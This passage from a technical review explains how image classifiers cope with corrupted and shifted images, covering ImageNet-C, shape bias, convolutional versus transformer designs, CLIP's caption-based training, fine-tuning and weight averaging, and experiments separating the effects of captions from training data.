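The formula uses the closest training alteration rather than the average one because a network needs only a few similar examples. In one experiment, researchers mixed impulse noise and motion blur in the training images. The error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

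They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 with all 512 combinations of nine simple operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so training on more similar alterations generally meant fewer mistakes. The earlier finding that training on salt-and-pepper noise didn't help with uniform noise shows that training on one alteration doesn't always help with another that looks similar to a person.

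If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues designed 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C, setting their strength so that a standard ResNet-50 found the two sets about equally hard. The last column is calculated from the error rates:

| Training of ResNet-50 | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar corruptions | Share of the gain kept |
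|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | – |
| Noise in square patches | 49.3% | 56.6% | 13% |
| Stylised images added | 52.4% | 55.8% | 33% |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60% |
| DeepAugment | 46.6% | 51.0% | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 55% |

The narrowest method, noise in patches, lost nearly all its advantage, while AugMix and DeepAugment kept more than half. Five models that didn't rely mainly on altered images showed no consistent drop, which is evidence that the new set isn't simply harder.

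The gains on individual corruptions still vary widely around the average. DeepAugment with AugMix reduced the error on one kind of wave-like noise by 31 points, but by only about 2 points on a corruption called "inverse sparkles". Much of AugMix's remaining gain comes from a speckle corruption that resembles ImageNet-C's impulse noise. Without that corruption and a checkerboard pattern, its error would be 54.3%, compared with 57.4% for standard training.

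Mintun and colleagues suggest that resemblance could also explain the dispute between Taori and Hendrycks, since the two groups used different real images. They didn't test this, but the explanation fits the results on blur and on French shopfronts.

### Did stylised training work because of shape?

Geirhos and colleagues attributed the robustness of their stylised network to its use of shape, which noise and rain damage less than texture. But repainting the training images also exposes a network to many styles, and that variety could itself improve robustness. *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?* (Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021) separated the two explanations by training networks on edge maps, which show an object's contours but no texture.

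One comparison trained ResNet-18 networks on 20 ImageNet classes, first using edge maps or stylised images and then using those together with ordinary photographs. On 400 images with conflicting cues, a standard network chose the category that matched the shape 63 times, the stylised network 144 times and the edge network 155 times. The edge network was also the least accurate on photographs cut into a four-by-four grid and shuffled, which also suggests that it depended on larger structures. However, only stylised training consistently improved results on corrupted images.

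Mummadi and colleagues painted styles onto edge maps, then blended each result with the original photograph. Networks trained on the blended images were the most robust to corruptions but had a much lower shape bias than networks trained on the painted edges alone. The researchers conclude that the variety of styles makes networks robust and that shape bias is a by-product. Their networks were small and had few classes to learn, so the results could differ on the full ImageNet, but the experiment shows that a network can gain shape bias without gaining robustness.

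In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) found that no single bias they tested explains how well ImageNet models generalise. Increasing one bias, such as shape bias, is therefore an unreliable way to make a network robust.

### Was convolution to blame?

A different architecture might solve the problem if altered images didn't. Early studies found vision transformers much more robust than convolutional networks, but Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, objected that the models often differed in size, training data and training method. They compared the two designs under the same conditions. According to *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), they mainly compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer of similar capacity, and trained both with the same optimiser and the same altered images.

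With matched training, the transformer was no longer more robust than the convolutional network to adversarial attacks. It still did better on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-C and stylised images, which Bai and colleagues attributed to self-attention, the operation that lets image patches exchange information.

*Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) disputes the self-attention explanation. The researchers copied some of the other differences between transformers and ResNet-50 into convolutional networks, without adding self-attention. They cut the image into patches at the first layer, used larger filters, and removed some of the layers that rescale feature maps or set negative values to zero. These changes made the networks more robust on images unlike the training data, so self-attention isn't the only possible source of transformers' advantage.

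The best design also depends on the test. *Robust Principles* (2023) found that cutting the image into patches improved adversarial robustness over the original ResNet-50, but that overlapping filters that shrink the image more gradually improved it further.

In Mintun and colleagues' results, a small vision transformer had an error of 44.5% on ImageNet-C, and ResNeSt-50, a later relative of ResNet-50, had 44.4%. On the dissimilar corruptions, the figures were 41.1% and 41.6% respectively. The two models were trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture, but it shows that a convolutional network can match a transformer on corrupted images. The training recipe also matters, since a modern one more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept when researchers shuffled small pieces of the image.

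### Retraining only the last layer

A network can fail on shifted images because it never learned a useful feature or because it gives that feature too little weight. The second problem is much easier to fix. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) argue in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* that retraining the final layer can be enough, which implies that the earlier layers already contain the features the network needs.

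The earlier example of watering cans and teapots shows how this could work. The grass had nine times the influence of the spout, so the model mistook indoor watering cans for teapots. If we freeze the features and retrain the two weights on photographs in which half the watering cans and half the teapots stand on grass, the grass no longer helps predict the label. Its weight moves towards zero, while the spout's weight grows until the network recognises watering cans both indoors and on grass.

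This remedy needs images in which the shortcut fails, and someone has to know about the shortcut to collect them. It also can't add a feature that the earlier layers discarded, so if the network had never detected spouts, no choice of final weights would help.

Mummadi and colleagues found a similar effect with corruptions. They took a network trained on ordinary photographs and adjusted only the numbers that rescale and shift its feature maps, leaving the filters unchanged. This considerably increased the network's shape bias when they used stylised images, and its robustness when they used corrupted ones. The network must already have had useful filters, but it needed examples of the new conditions to use them.

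The end of a network may have fewer robust features to recover than the middle. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) measured features at successive depths and found that fewer of them withstood noise and fog in the later stages. Retraining the last layer can only reweight the features that reach it.

### How far does ImageNet-only training reach?

Recent work still treats corruption as an open problem. *From Snow to Rain* (2026) notes that models trained only on clean images can lose more than half their accuracy, and studies generative models that learn realistic weather effects from real pictures. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) combines stylisation with other alterations. Its tests include Mintun's dissimilar corruptions, but on datasets of small images rather than ImageNet. Other researchers no longer train from scratch, and *Distilling Vision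 Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) cites evidence that adapting a model already trained on a very large dataset can produce a substantially more robust model than training a new one.

Hendrycks and colleagues compared the two approaches on ResNeXt-101, a larger convolutional network. One version trained on ImageNet with DeepAugment and AugMix, and another trained first on about a billion Instagram images, with their hashtags as labels. These are again error rates:

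| Training of ResNeXt-101 | ImageNet | ImageNet-C (mCE) | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20.7% | 66.7% | 57.5% | 89.8% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 20.1% | 44.5% | 47.9% | 88.5% |
| Instagram images first | 17.8% | 51.7% | 24.2% | 54.6% |

An mCE of 44.5% corresponds to an accuracy of about 65% on corrupted images, compared with 80% on clean ones. Training on altered ImageNet images therefore improved accuracy on corrupted images more than training on a thousand times as much labelled data. But the same network still misclassified nearly half of the art in ImageNet-R and almost 90% of ImageNet-A, where the Instagram images helped far more. These results date from 2020, and newer training recipes may do better.

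The gain on ImageNet-R may be weak evidence of robustness, because people post many drawings and paintings on Instagram, whereas ImageNet's collectors tried to exclude them. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on the larger ImageNet collection, which adds more images of the same kind as ImageNet's, lowered its error on ImageNet-R only from 63.9% to 62.8%.

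## What changed with models trained on web images and their captions?

Models trained on web images and their captions lost much less accuracy on drawings, unusual viewpoints and other unfamiliar images than models trained on ImageNet. The best CLIP model of 2021 was as accurate on ImageNet as a ResNet-101, but it recognised 89% of the art in ImageNet-R, compared with 38% for the ResNet. Further training on ImageNet can undo part of this gain. Newer models score higher on the same tests, including one trained without captions.

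### How CLIP learns from captions

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), by Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI, introduced CLIP. The researchers collected 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. A caption can mention anything in the picture, whereas an ImageNet label is one of 1,000 class names.

CLIP learns by matching. OpenAI's *CLIP*, a shorter account of the project, describes the task as finding an image's own caption among 32,768 randomly chosen ones. Each training step works like this:

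1. An image encoder turns every image in the batch into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns every caption into a list of the same length.
2. The computer scales each list, treated as a vector, to length 1. Multiplying two vectors entry by entry and adding the products then gives their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
3. It calculates the similarity of every image to every caption.
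4. It adjusts both encoders to make the true pairs more similar and the false pairs less similar.

If *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity of image *i* to caption *j* in a batch of *N* pairs, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \ln\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The first fraction is the probability of choosing the right caption for image *i*, and the second is the probability of choosing the right image for caption *i*. The loss is symmetric because it gives both directions equal weight. The temperature τ, which CLIP also learns, controls how strongly small differences in similarity affect the probabilities.

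### Classification without labelled examples

After this training, CLIP can classify images into categories for which it had no labelled training examples. The user puts each class name into a phrase, such as "a photo of a teapot", and the text encoder turns each phrase into a vector. CLIP picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's vector.

Suppose a picture of a teapot has the similarities in the table. Dividing them by τ and applying softmax gives the probabilities:

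| Sentence | Cosine similarity | Probability with τ = 0.01 | Probability with τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a teapot" | 0.28 | 95.0% | 34.3% |
| "a photo of a watering can" | 0.25 | 4.7% | 33.3% |
| "a photo of a dog" | 0.22 | 0.2% | 32.3% |

The temperature changes CLIP's confidence but not which caption it ranks highest. A low temperature helps in training because cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2, so without it even a perfect match would get only a small share of the probability among thousands of captions.

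The sentence vectors do the same job as the last layer of weights in an ordinary classifier, so a user can change the classes by writing new sentences. The wording matters, and OpenAI notes that finding a good phrase can take trial and error. To depend less on any one phrase, researchers often average the vectors of several sentences about the same class. The sentences that *Perception Encoder* (2025) lists for ImageNet include "a sketch of a {c}", "the origami {c}" and "a jpeg corrupted photo of a {c}", where {c} stands for the class name. A classifier built from these sentences reflects the idea that a drawing can count as a teapot, which ImageNet's labels rarely convey.

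### CLIP and a ResNet with equal ImageNet accuracy

Radford and colleagues compared their best CLIP model, a vision transformer called ViT-L/14@336px, with a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. CLIP classified the images zero-shot, without training on ImageNet's labels. These are the top-1 accuracies:

| Test set | ResNet-101 | Zero-shot CLIP | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% | 0 |
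| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% | 5.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% | 51.2 |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% | 39.7 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% | 35.0 |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% | 74.4 |

The two models had the same ImageNet accuracy, so that can't explain the differences. Radford and colleagues found that, averaged over these five sets and two sets of video frames, CLIP models closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and on the shifted images.

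The largest difference in the table, on ImageNet-A, is also the least informative, because that dataset consists of images a ResNet-50 misclassified, and a ResNet-101 is a similar model with many of the same weaknesses. Without ImageNet-A, CLIP still leads by a wide margin, with an average accuracy of 72.9% compared with 40.0% for the ResNet. CLIP's lead is smallest, at 5.8 points, on ImageNetV2, where the photographs are most like ImageNet's.

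CLIP's ObjectNet score includes a small advantage from its flexible classes. Its accuracy rose by 2.3 points when Radford and colleagues replaced ImageNet's class names with ObjectNet's. A ResNet can't change its list of classes, so for one of the video sets, researchers had to count its answers "baseball player", "bridegroom" and "scuba diver" as "person". CLIP could use "person" as a class, and using each set's own class names raised its accuracy on those videos by 26.9 points.

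ImageNet-R has only 200 classes, which leaves fewer wrong answers to choose from than ImageNet does, so CLIP's higher score on ImageNet-R doesn't show that art is easier for it than photographs. CLIP did poorly on some simple images. OpenAI reports that it recognised only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard collection, compared with 99.75% for people. It was barely better than guessing at how many objects an image contained.

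### Convolutional CLIP models gained too

Radford and colleagues report that every zero-shot CLIP model, including those with convolutional image encoders, had much higher effective robustness than standard ImageNet models. Architecture alone therefore doesn't explain the difference in the table, even though the ResNet-101 is a convolutional network and the best CLIP model is a vision transformer.

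CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder has a zero-shot accuracy of about 60% on ImageNet, according to *Interpreting CLIP* (2023). That is 16 points below the ResNet-101, yet *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based Clip Adaptation* (2026) reports that this model scored 24.1% on ImageNet-A, where the ResNet-101 scored 2.7%. Some of this advantage comes from how the images were chosen, since a ResNet-50 with different training will make different mistakes. Even so, a convolutional encoder doesn't prevent a model from recognising many of these objects.

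*SI-Score* (2021) tested the effect of varying the position, rotation and size of objects. CLIP with a ResNet-50 encoder was more robust to rotation than both an ordinary ResNet-50 and CLIP with a small vision transformer. For size, CLIP was perhaps slightly better on small objects and the ordinary ResNet-50 on medium-sized ones.

OpenAI said it used vision transformers for efficiency, because they needed about a third of the computing power of a standard ResNet. Convolutional networks and transformers can be almost equally accurate when trained on the same images. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) lists zero-shot ImageNet accuracies of 66.3% for a convolutional ConvNeXt and 67.0% for a vision transformer of similar size, both trained with CLIP's method on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images.

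CLIP's training method isn't enough by itself to make a model robust. A CLIP-style ResNet-50 trained only on captioned ImageNet photographs scored just 3.0% on ImageNet-A, according to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022).

### How training on ImageNet erodes the gain

Developers often want more accuracy on their own classes than zero-shot classification gives, so they fine-tune the model, which means training it further on labelled examples. Radford and colleagues tried a mild version of this, leaving CLIP's image encoder unchanged and training a new final layer on ImageNet's labels.

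Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, a gain that Radford and colleagues compare to about three years of progress by the best models. Accuracy also rose by 5.8 points on ImageNetV2, but it fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on the sketches, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. An ordinary network that gained 9.2 points on ImageNet would also have improved on the shifted images, so CLIP lost almost all of its effective robustness even though its accuracy on those images changed only slightly.

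The encoder still computed the same features after this training, so the new layer must have weighted them differently. It may have given more weight to cues that are useful mainly in ImageNet's photographs, as the watering-can classifier did with grass. Radford and colleagues raise this possibility but say they have no confident answer. The gain on ImageNetV2 fits this explanation, because its photographs resemble ImageNet's in many ways.

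With 16 labelled images per class, the new classifier matched zero-shot CLIP on ImageNet but was less accurate on the shifted images. Training on more examples raised its ImageNet accuracy but gradually reduced its effective robustness, most of which was gone by the time it trained on all the images.

Fine-tuning every layer harms robustness more. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021), Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues trained the same CLIP model this way. It reached 86.2% on ImageNet, but its average accuracy on the five shifted sets fell from 73.4% to 68.6%. *Interpreting CLIP* reports a similar result for a smaller transformer trained on two billion captioned images. Fine-tuning raised its ImageNet accuracy from 66% to 76% but lowered its average on the same five sets from 54% to 48%.

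A developer who checks only ImageNet accuracy can miss this damage. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned a medium-sized CLIP model with two learning rates, and the results differed by only 0.3 points on ImageNet but by as much as 8 points on shifted images.

### Averaging the weights

Wortsman and colleagues found that they could keep most of the benefits of both models by averaging their weights. If θ₀ stands for the weights of the zero-shot model and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned one, the new weights are

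$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

With α = 0.5, every weight is halfway between its two values. The researchers call the method WiSE-FT, short for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning. It produces a single network, so classifying an image takes no more computation than before.

The table shows top-1 accuracy for the large CLIP model. The zero-shot scores differ slightly from those of Radford and colleagues because Wortsman and colleagues reran the model with their own code and used ImageNet's class names for ObjectNet.

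| Test set | Zero-shot | Final layer fine-tuned | All layers fine-tuned | Weights averaged (α = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
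| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 76.9% |

Averaging the zero-shot model with the one that had all layers fine-tuned produced a network that beat both on every test. But it recovered only part of the robustness, relative to ImageNet accuracy, that fine-tuning had removed. The zero-shot model's average accuracy on the shifted sets was 3.2 points below its ImageNet accuracy. This gap grew to 17.6 points after fine-tuning all the layers, and averaging reduced it to 9.9.

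The reason this works is easiest to see when fine-tuning changes only the final layer, because averaging the weights then gives the same result as averaging the two models' scores. Suppose the zero-shot model gives a sketch of a teapot 5 points for "teapot" and 1 for "watering can", while the fine-tuned model gives it 2 and 3. The averages are 3.5 and 2, so the combined model answers "teapot". The zero-shot model determines the answer because it is more confident. Wortsman and colleagues found that the zero-shot model was more confident on shifted images and the fine-tuned one on ImageNet.

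This explanation doesn't carry over directly to networks in which every layer has changed. Averaging the weights of two networks trained from separate random starting points normally gives a network no better than random guessing. Here the fine-tuned network started from the zero-shot weights, which probably kept the two similar enough to average. Wortsman and colleagues describe exactly why averaging works as an open problem.

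Averaging also helped on images less closely related to ImageNet. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised accuracy by 3.5 points on satellite images from new conditions and by 6.2 points on wildlife photographs from new places, even though the zero-shot model had scored below 30% on both. The method does not depend on captions, since it also worked, with smaller gains, for a vision transformer first trained on 300 million labelled images.

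### Do the models make the same mistakes as people?

Radford and colleagues had five people each sort 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds. They averaged 53.7% without example pictures and 75.7% after seeing one picture of each breed, while CLIP scored 93.5% without labelled examples. CLIP had probably seen many captions that named breeds, so this isn't a fair test of eyesight. But the breeds that were hardest for CLIP also tended to be hard for people.

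Two viewers can find the same breeds hard and still fail on different photographs. Error consistency compares them image by image. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) explains why plain agreement is misleading: two accurate viewers will agree on most images simply because both are usually right. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right or both be wrong on a share of images equal to

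$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

If *c*_obs is the share on which this actually happens, error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose a person and a model each get 900 of 1,000 images right. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree, meaning both be right or both be wrong, on 82% of the images, and κ would be 0. If they share half their mistakes, both are wrong on 50 images and both are right on 850, so they agree on 90% and κ is 0.08 / 0.18, or about 0.44. If they share none, they still agree on 80% of the images, but κ is −0.11. κ does not depend on which wrong answer each gives, so a person who calls a cat a dog and a model that calls it a bottle count as agreeing.

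In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Robert Geirhos and colleagues used this measure alongside accuracy. They collected 85,120 answers from 90 people on distorted and unusual images, such as sketches, silhouettes and noisy photographs. They gave the same images to models, including CLIP, that differed in architecture, training objective and amount of training data.

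The best models were more accurate than people on most of these image sets. People saw each picture only briefly, so this result applies only to quick recognition. It is still a large change from 2018, when people clearly outperformed convolutional networks under most kinds of distortion.

The models' similarity to people in their mistakes had improved less. Models still tended to fail on different images from people, while most models failed on the same images as each other, even when they were trained in very different ways. Training on ten to a thousand times as many images often brought a model's mistakes closer to people's. The success in the title is "partial" because a model can match human accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures and still not recognise objects the way people do.

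### Shape bias in larger models

Shape bias has also moved towards the human level. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) describe ViT-22B, a vision transformer more than five times as large as the biggest comparable one before it. On images whose shape and texture conflict, it had a shape bias of 87%, compared with about 22% for a standard ResNet-50 and 96% for people. ViT-22B learned from labelled images, so a high shape bias doesn't require captions.

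Like other shape-bias scores, this one excludes images for which the model's answer matched neither the shape nor the texture, and it doesn't distinguish whole outlines from short pieces of edge.

Language can change a model's preference for shape or texture without changing the image encoder. In a vision-language model, an image encoder passes its features to a language model, which answers questions about the picture. Gavrikov and colleagues tested such models on the cue-conflict images in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024). One version of InstructBLIP had a shape bias of 68.2% when it chose from a list of categories and 67.1% when it described the image freely. It named one of the two cues in about 80% of the images in both cases, so the shape-bias formula left out fewer answers than it did for the ResNet-50 tested by Hermann and colleagues.

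The researchers then reworded the prompts to favour shape or texture. This shifted the models' shape bias without much effect on how often they named one of the two cues. Prompts that favoured texture worked better than those that favoured shape. The features passed to the language model must therefore contain information about both cues, and the prompt influences which one determines the answer. Hermann and colleagues had similarly found that ordinary convolutional networks contain shape information they do not use.

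Systems with larger language models did not reliably have a higher shape bias. GPT-4V, OpenAI's 2023 model that accepts images, had one of the lowest shape biases in the study. Shape bias in these systems depends partly on the prompt, so a single score applies to a model with a particular prompt.

### Newer encoders and training without captions

Several later encoders kept CLIP's idea of matching images with text but changed the training. *SigLIP 2* (2025) added tasks that teach the encoder about image details, selected its training examples more actively and used text in many languages. *Perception Encoder* also learns from captions.

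DINOv3 is a test of whether captions are needed at all. It learns from images alone, mainly by giving similar descriptions to different views of the same picture. Because it never sees class names during this training, researchers then train a final layer on ImageNet's labels, as Radford and colleagues did with CLIP. This makes it possible to compare the two models under the same kind of fine-tuning:

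| Test set | CLIP (2021), final layer trained on ImageNet | DINOv3 (2025), final layer trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 85.4% | 88.4% |
| ImageNetV2 | 75.9% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet-R | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 57.4% | 71.3% |
| ObjectNet | 66.2% | 79.0% |
| ImageNet-A | 75.3% | 86.9% |

DINOv3 was 3.0 points more accurate on ImageNet and, on average, 10.1 points more accurate on the shifted sets. It also beat zero-shot CLIP on every shifted set. This shows that a model can reach these scores without captions, but not that training without captions is better, because DINOv3 is a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters, and used higher-resolution images.

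Caption-free training had earlier been less successful. *DINOv2* (2023) reports that its best model beat the strongest caption-trained one on ImageNet-A but did worse on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model was about level with SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder on art and sketches. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, it scored slightly below Perception Encoder and above SigLIP 2. It was the most robust model compared on ImageNet-C, with an mCE of 19.6%, while *DINOv2* gives 45.3% for OpenCLIP, a large open version of CLIP. SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder had also overtaken ViT-22B on ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

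Zero-shot scores have risen too. *TuringViT* (2026) compares its encoder with other recent ones on ImageNet and the five shifted sets. The scores on ImageNet-Sketch range from 69.8% to 75.5%, compared with 60.2% for CLIP in 2021. TuringViT improved most clearly on ImageNet, ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, but its largest version did worse than SigLIP 2 on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. *TuringViT* uses the average of all six scores as its main measure of robustness. Because that average includes ImageNet, a model could raise it without improving on shifted images.

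The general-purpose AI models of 2026 are harder to place on the same scale. The ImageNet score that Volkov and colleagues report for GPT-5.4 comes from ordinary photographs, so it doesn't measure robustness. *AdaLoop* (2026) tested newer models on VisRO, a set of 24 visual tasks such as counting points, completing jigsaws and recognising folded shapes. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the standard version and 80.6% on a shifted version, Gemini 4 Argon scored 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 71.3% and 48.7%. The models answered without training on either version, so the shifted version may simply be harder. The tasks also depend more on spatial reasoning than on naming objects, so a model could score low on them and still recognise sketches very well.

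## Did the gain come from the data, the language or familiar test conditions?

Most of the gain came from the training images. Captions made it practical to collect varied images, but they had little direct effect on robustness when researchers trained models on the same images with and without them. The gain on drawings and paintings depended heavily on having such pictures in the training data, though not on having near-copies of the test images. The best recent models also match people on artificial distortions that are probably rare on the web.

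### The same photographs with captions and with labels

CLIP was trained on more images than an ordinary ImageNet network, and on different ones, with captions instead of labels and a loss that matches images with text. To separate the effects of these differences, Alex Fang and colleagues needed images with both captions and labels. ImageNet has only labels, but many of its photographs came from Flickr, and an early release listed their web addresses. For *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, they used those addresses to recover the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 training images. The text names the ImageNet class for 94% of them, though sometimes indirectly, as in the title "SILENT ROCKER" for a rocking chair.

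The researchers trained CLIP's ResNet-50 image encoder on this set, called ImageNet-Captions, once with the captions and once with the labels. Training with labels gave much higher accuracy, so the fair comparison is with a network that had labels for only 30% of the images and was about as accurate on ImageNet as the caption-trained one:

| Test set | Captions, all images | Labels, 30% of images | Labels, all images |
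|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 31.5% | 29.3% | 48.7% |
| ImageNetV2 | 24.0% | 23.1% | 40.0% |
| ImageNet-R | 10.9% | 10.8% | 21.6% |
| ObjectNet | 9.1% | 6.0% | 15.8% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 2.7% | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| ImageNet-A | 3.0% | 2.5% | 3.8% |

The first two networks did about equally well on the shifted images, though the one trained on captions did better on ObjectNet and the one trained on labels did better on sketches. Across a range of training-set sizes, both kinds of network followed roughly the same line, far below OpenAI's CLIP models.

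The low accuracy with captions seems to come from the text rather than the matching loss. When Fang and colleagues replaced every caption with a phrase such as "A photo of a payphone", ImageNet accuracy rose from 31.5% to 50.5%, slightly above that of the label-trained network. To test whether half a million captions were too few to learn language from, they also started with OpenAI's text encoder, which had already learned from 400 million. That raised accuracy from 31.5% to as much as 38.3%. Neither change improved effective robustness, which is robustness relative to ImageNet accuracy.

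This is good evidence that adding captions to ordinary photographs doesn't make models trained on them robust, but weaker evidence about captions in general. ImageNet has few drawings, so a benefit that appears only with varied pictures could not have shown up here. The accuracies on sketches, 2.7% and 3.6%, are also too close to zero for us to learn much from them.

### Changing the source of the images

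Fang and colleagues then kept the method and changed the pictures. YFCC-15M is a set of about 15 million captioned Flickr images that nobody selected to fit ImageNet's classes. A vision transformer trained on it with CLIP's method scored 37.9% on ImageNet and averaged 19.9% on the shifted sets. For comparison, networks trained on ImageNet-Captions labels that scored 33.8% and 41.2% on ImageNet averaged only 13.3% and 17.0% on the shifted sets, even without the very difficult ImageNet-A. (Those were ResNet-50s, so the architecture differs too.)

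To find out whether YFCC's captions were responsible, the researchers trained a second transformer almost without them:

1. They trained it on the images alone with SimCLR.
2. They searched the captions for ImageNet class names. A caption that mentioned exactly one class gave its image that label, and they discarded the rest. This left 1.7 million labelled images, or 11.4% of the set.
3. They trained the network further to predict these labels, with no text encoder.

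The model trained on labels taken from captions scored 35.7% on ImageNet and 18.8% on the shifted sets, nearly the same as CLIP. The method still relied on language for its labels, but it reduced each caption to at most one class name, and the model was still robust.

The experiments gave little support to two other explanations, the training loss and the wording of the prompts. Several methods that train a model to match altered versions of the same image, including SimCLR, gave little or no effective robustness when the training pictures came from ImageNet, so this kind of loss isn't enough to explain the gain. In more than a hundred experiments with the prompts used for zero-shot classification, some wordings increased effective robustness, but only by lowering the model's accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect.

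Fang and colleagues therefore credit the training distribution, meaning the kinds of pictures in the training set and how common each is. The number of pictures is a less likely cause, because training on fewer ImageNet images had left effective robustness about the same. The source website can't be the whole explanation either, since ImageNet-Captions and YFCC both come from Flickr. But their images were selected differently. ImageNet's collectors searched for a noun and kept clear examples of it, while YFCC contains whatever people uploaded with an English title or description.

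Training on more sources doesn't automatically make a model more robust. Thao Nguyen and colleagues examined mixtures of training data in *Quality Not Quantity* (2022). As Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues summarise the result in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), a model trained on two combined sources has an effective robustness between those of models trained on either source alone. If one source gives 10 points of effective robustness on some test and another gives 4, the mixture would give between 4 and 10. Adding a large but less suitable source can therefore make a model less robust than training on the better source alone.

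### Do captions help when the pictures are varied?

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) made the comparison that wasn't possible with ImageNet-Captions. They added pictures from DomainNet, a collection of photographs, clipart, infographics, paintings, sketches and very simple doodles in 345 classes. They controlled which styles and classes each model was trained on, then tested every model on the same 15 classes, including banana, lion and tractor, in one style at a time. No model in the table had been trained on these 15 classes in the test style, apart from any stray drawings among the photographs.

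| Training pictures | Clipart, captions | Clipart, labels | Sketches, captions | Sketches, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly photographs | 20.3% | 17.6% | 19.5% | 15.0% |
| Photographs and other styles | 27.4% | 30.8% | 30.1% | 27.4% |
| Photographs, and other classes in the test style | 17.1% | 13.2% | 19.2% | 12.0% |
| Photographs, other styles, and other classes in the test style | 27.6% | 25.0% | 28.1% | 22.2% |

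Models trained on captions did better than models trained on labels in seven of the eight comparisons, and their accuracy was about 3 points higher on average across all eight. Adding other styles to the photographs made a bigger difference, raising accuracy by 7 to 13 points whether the models learned from captions or labels.

Captions don't consistently help, either. When the training data included several styles but not the one tested, the label-trained network was more accurate on clipart, infographics, paintings and doodles, and the caption-trained network was more accurate only on sketches. Kempf and colleagues suggest that rich captions may explain CLIP's overall lead. That is possible for the photographs, which had real captions, but the drawings came with stock phrases such as "a sketch of a lion". The two kinds of network were also trained on different schedules, which could account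 for a few points.

An earlier experiment, in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (Feuer, Joshi and colleagues, 2023), found a small difference in the opposite direction. Captions and labels gave very similar accuracy with the smallest training sets, but labels gave better robustness with more data. A ResNet-50 trained with ordinary labels on 2.4 million images was about as robust as OpenAI's CLIP ResNet-50, which was trained on 400 million.

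The result shows that training on labels can produce this kind of robustness if the pictures are varied enough. These came from four collections, including YFCC and web images from LAION. But the task had 100 classes, and Feuer and colleagues chose the training pictures to match them, while CLIP was trained on web images of all kinds. People had also checked many of the labels. The result therefore doesn't show that 2.4 million images can replace 400 million for general use.

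### Does an ImageNet baseline flatter web-trained models?

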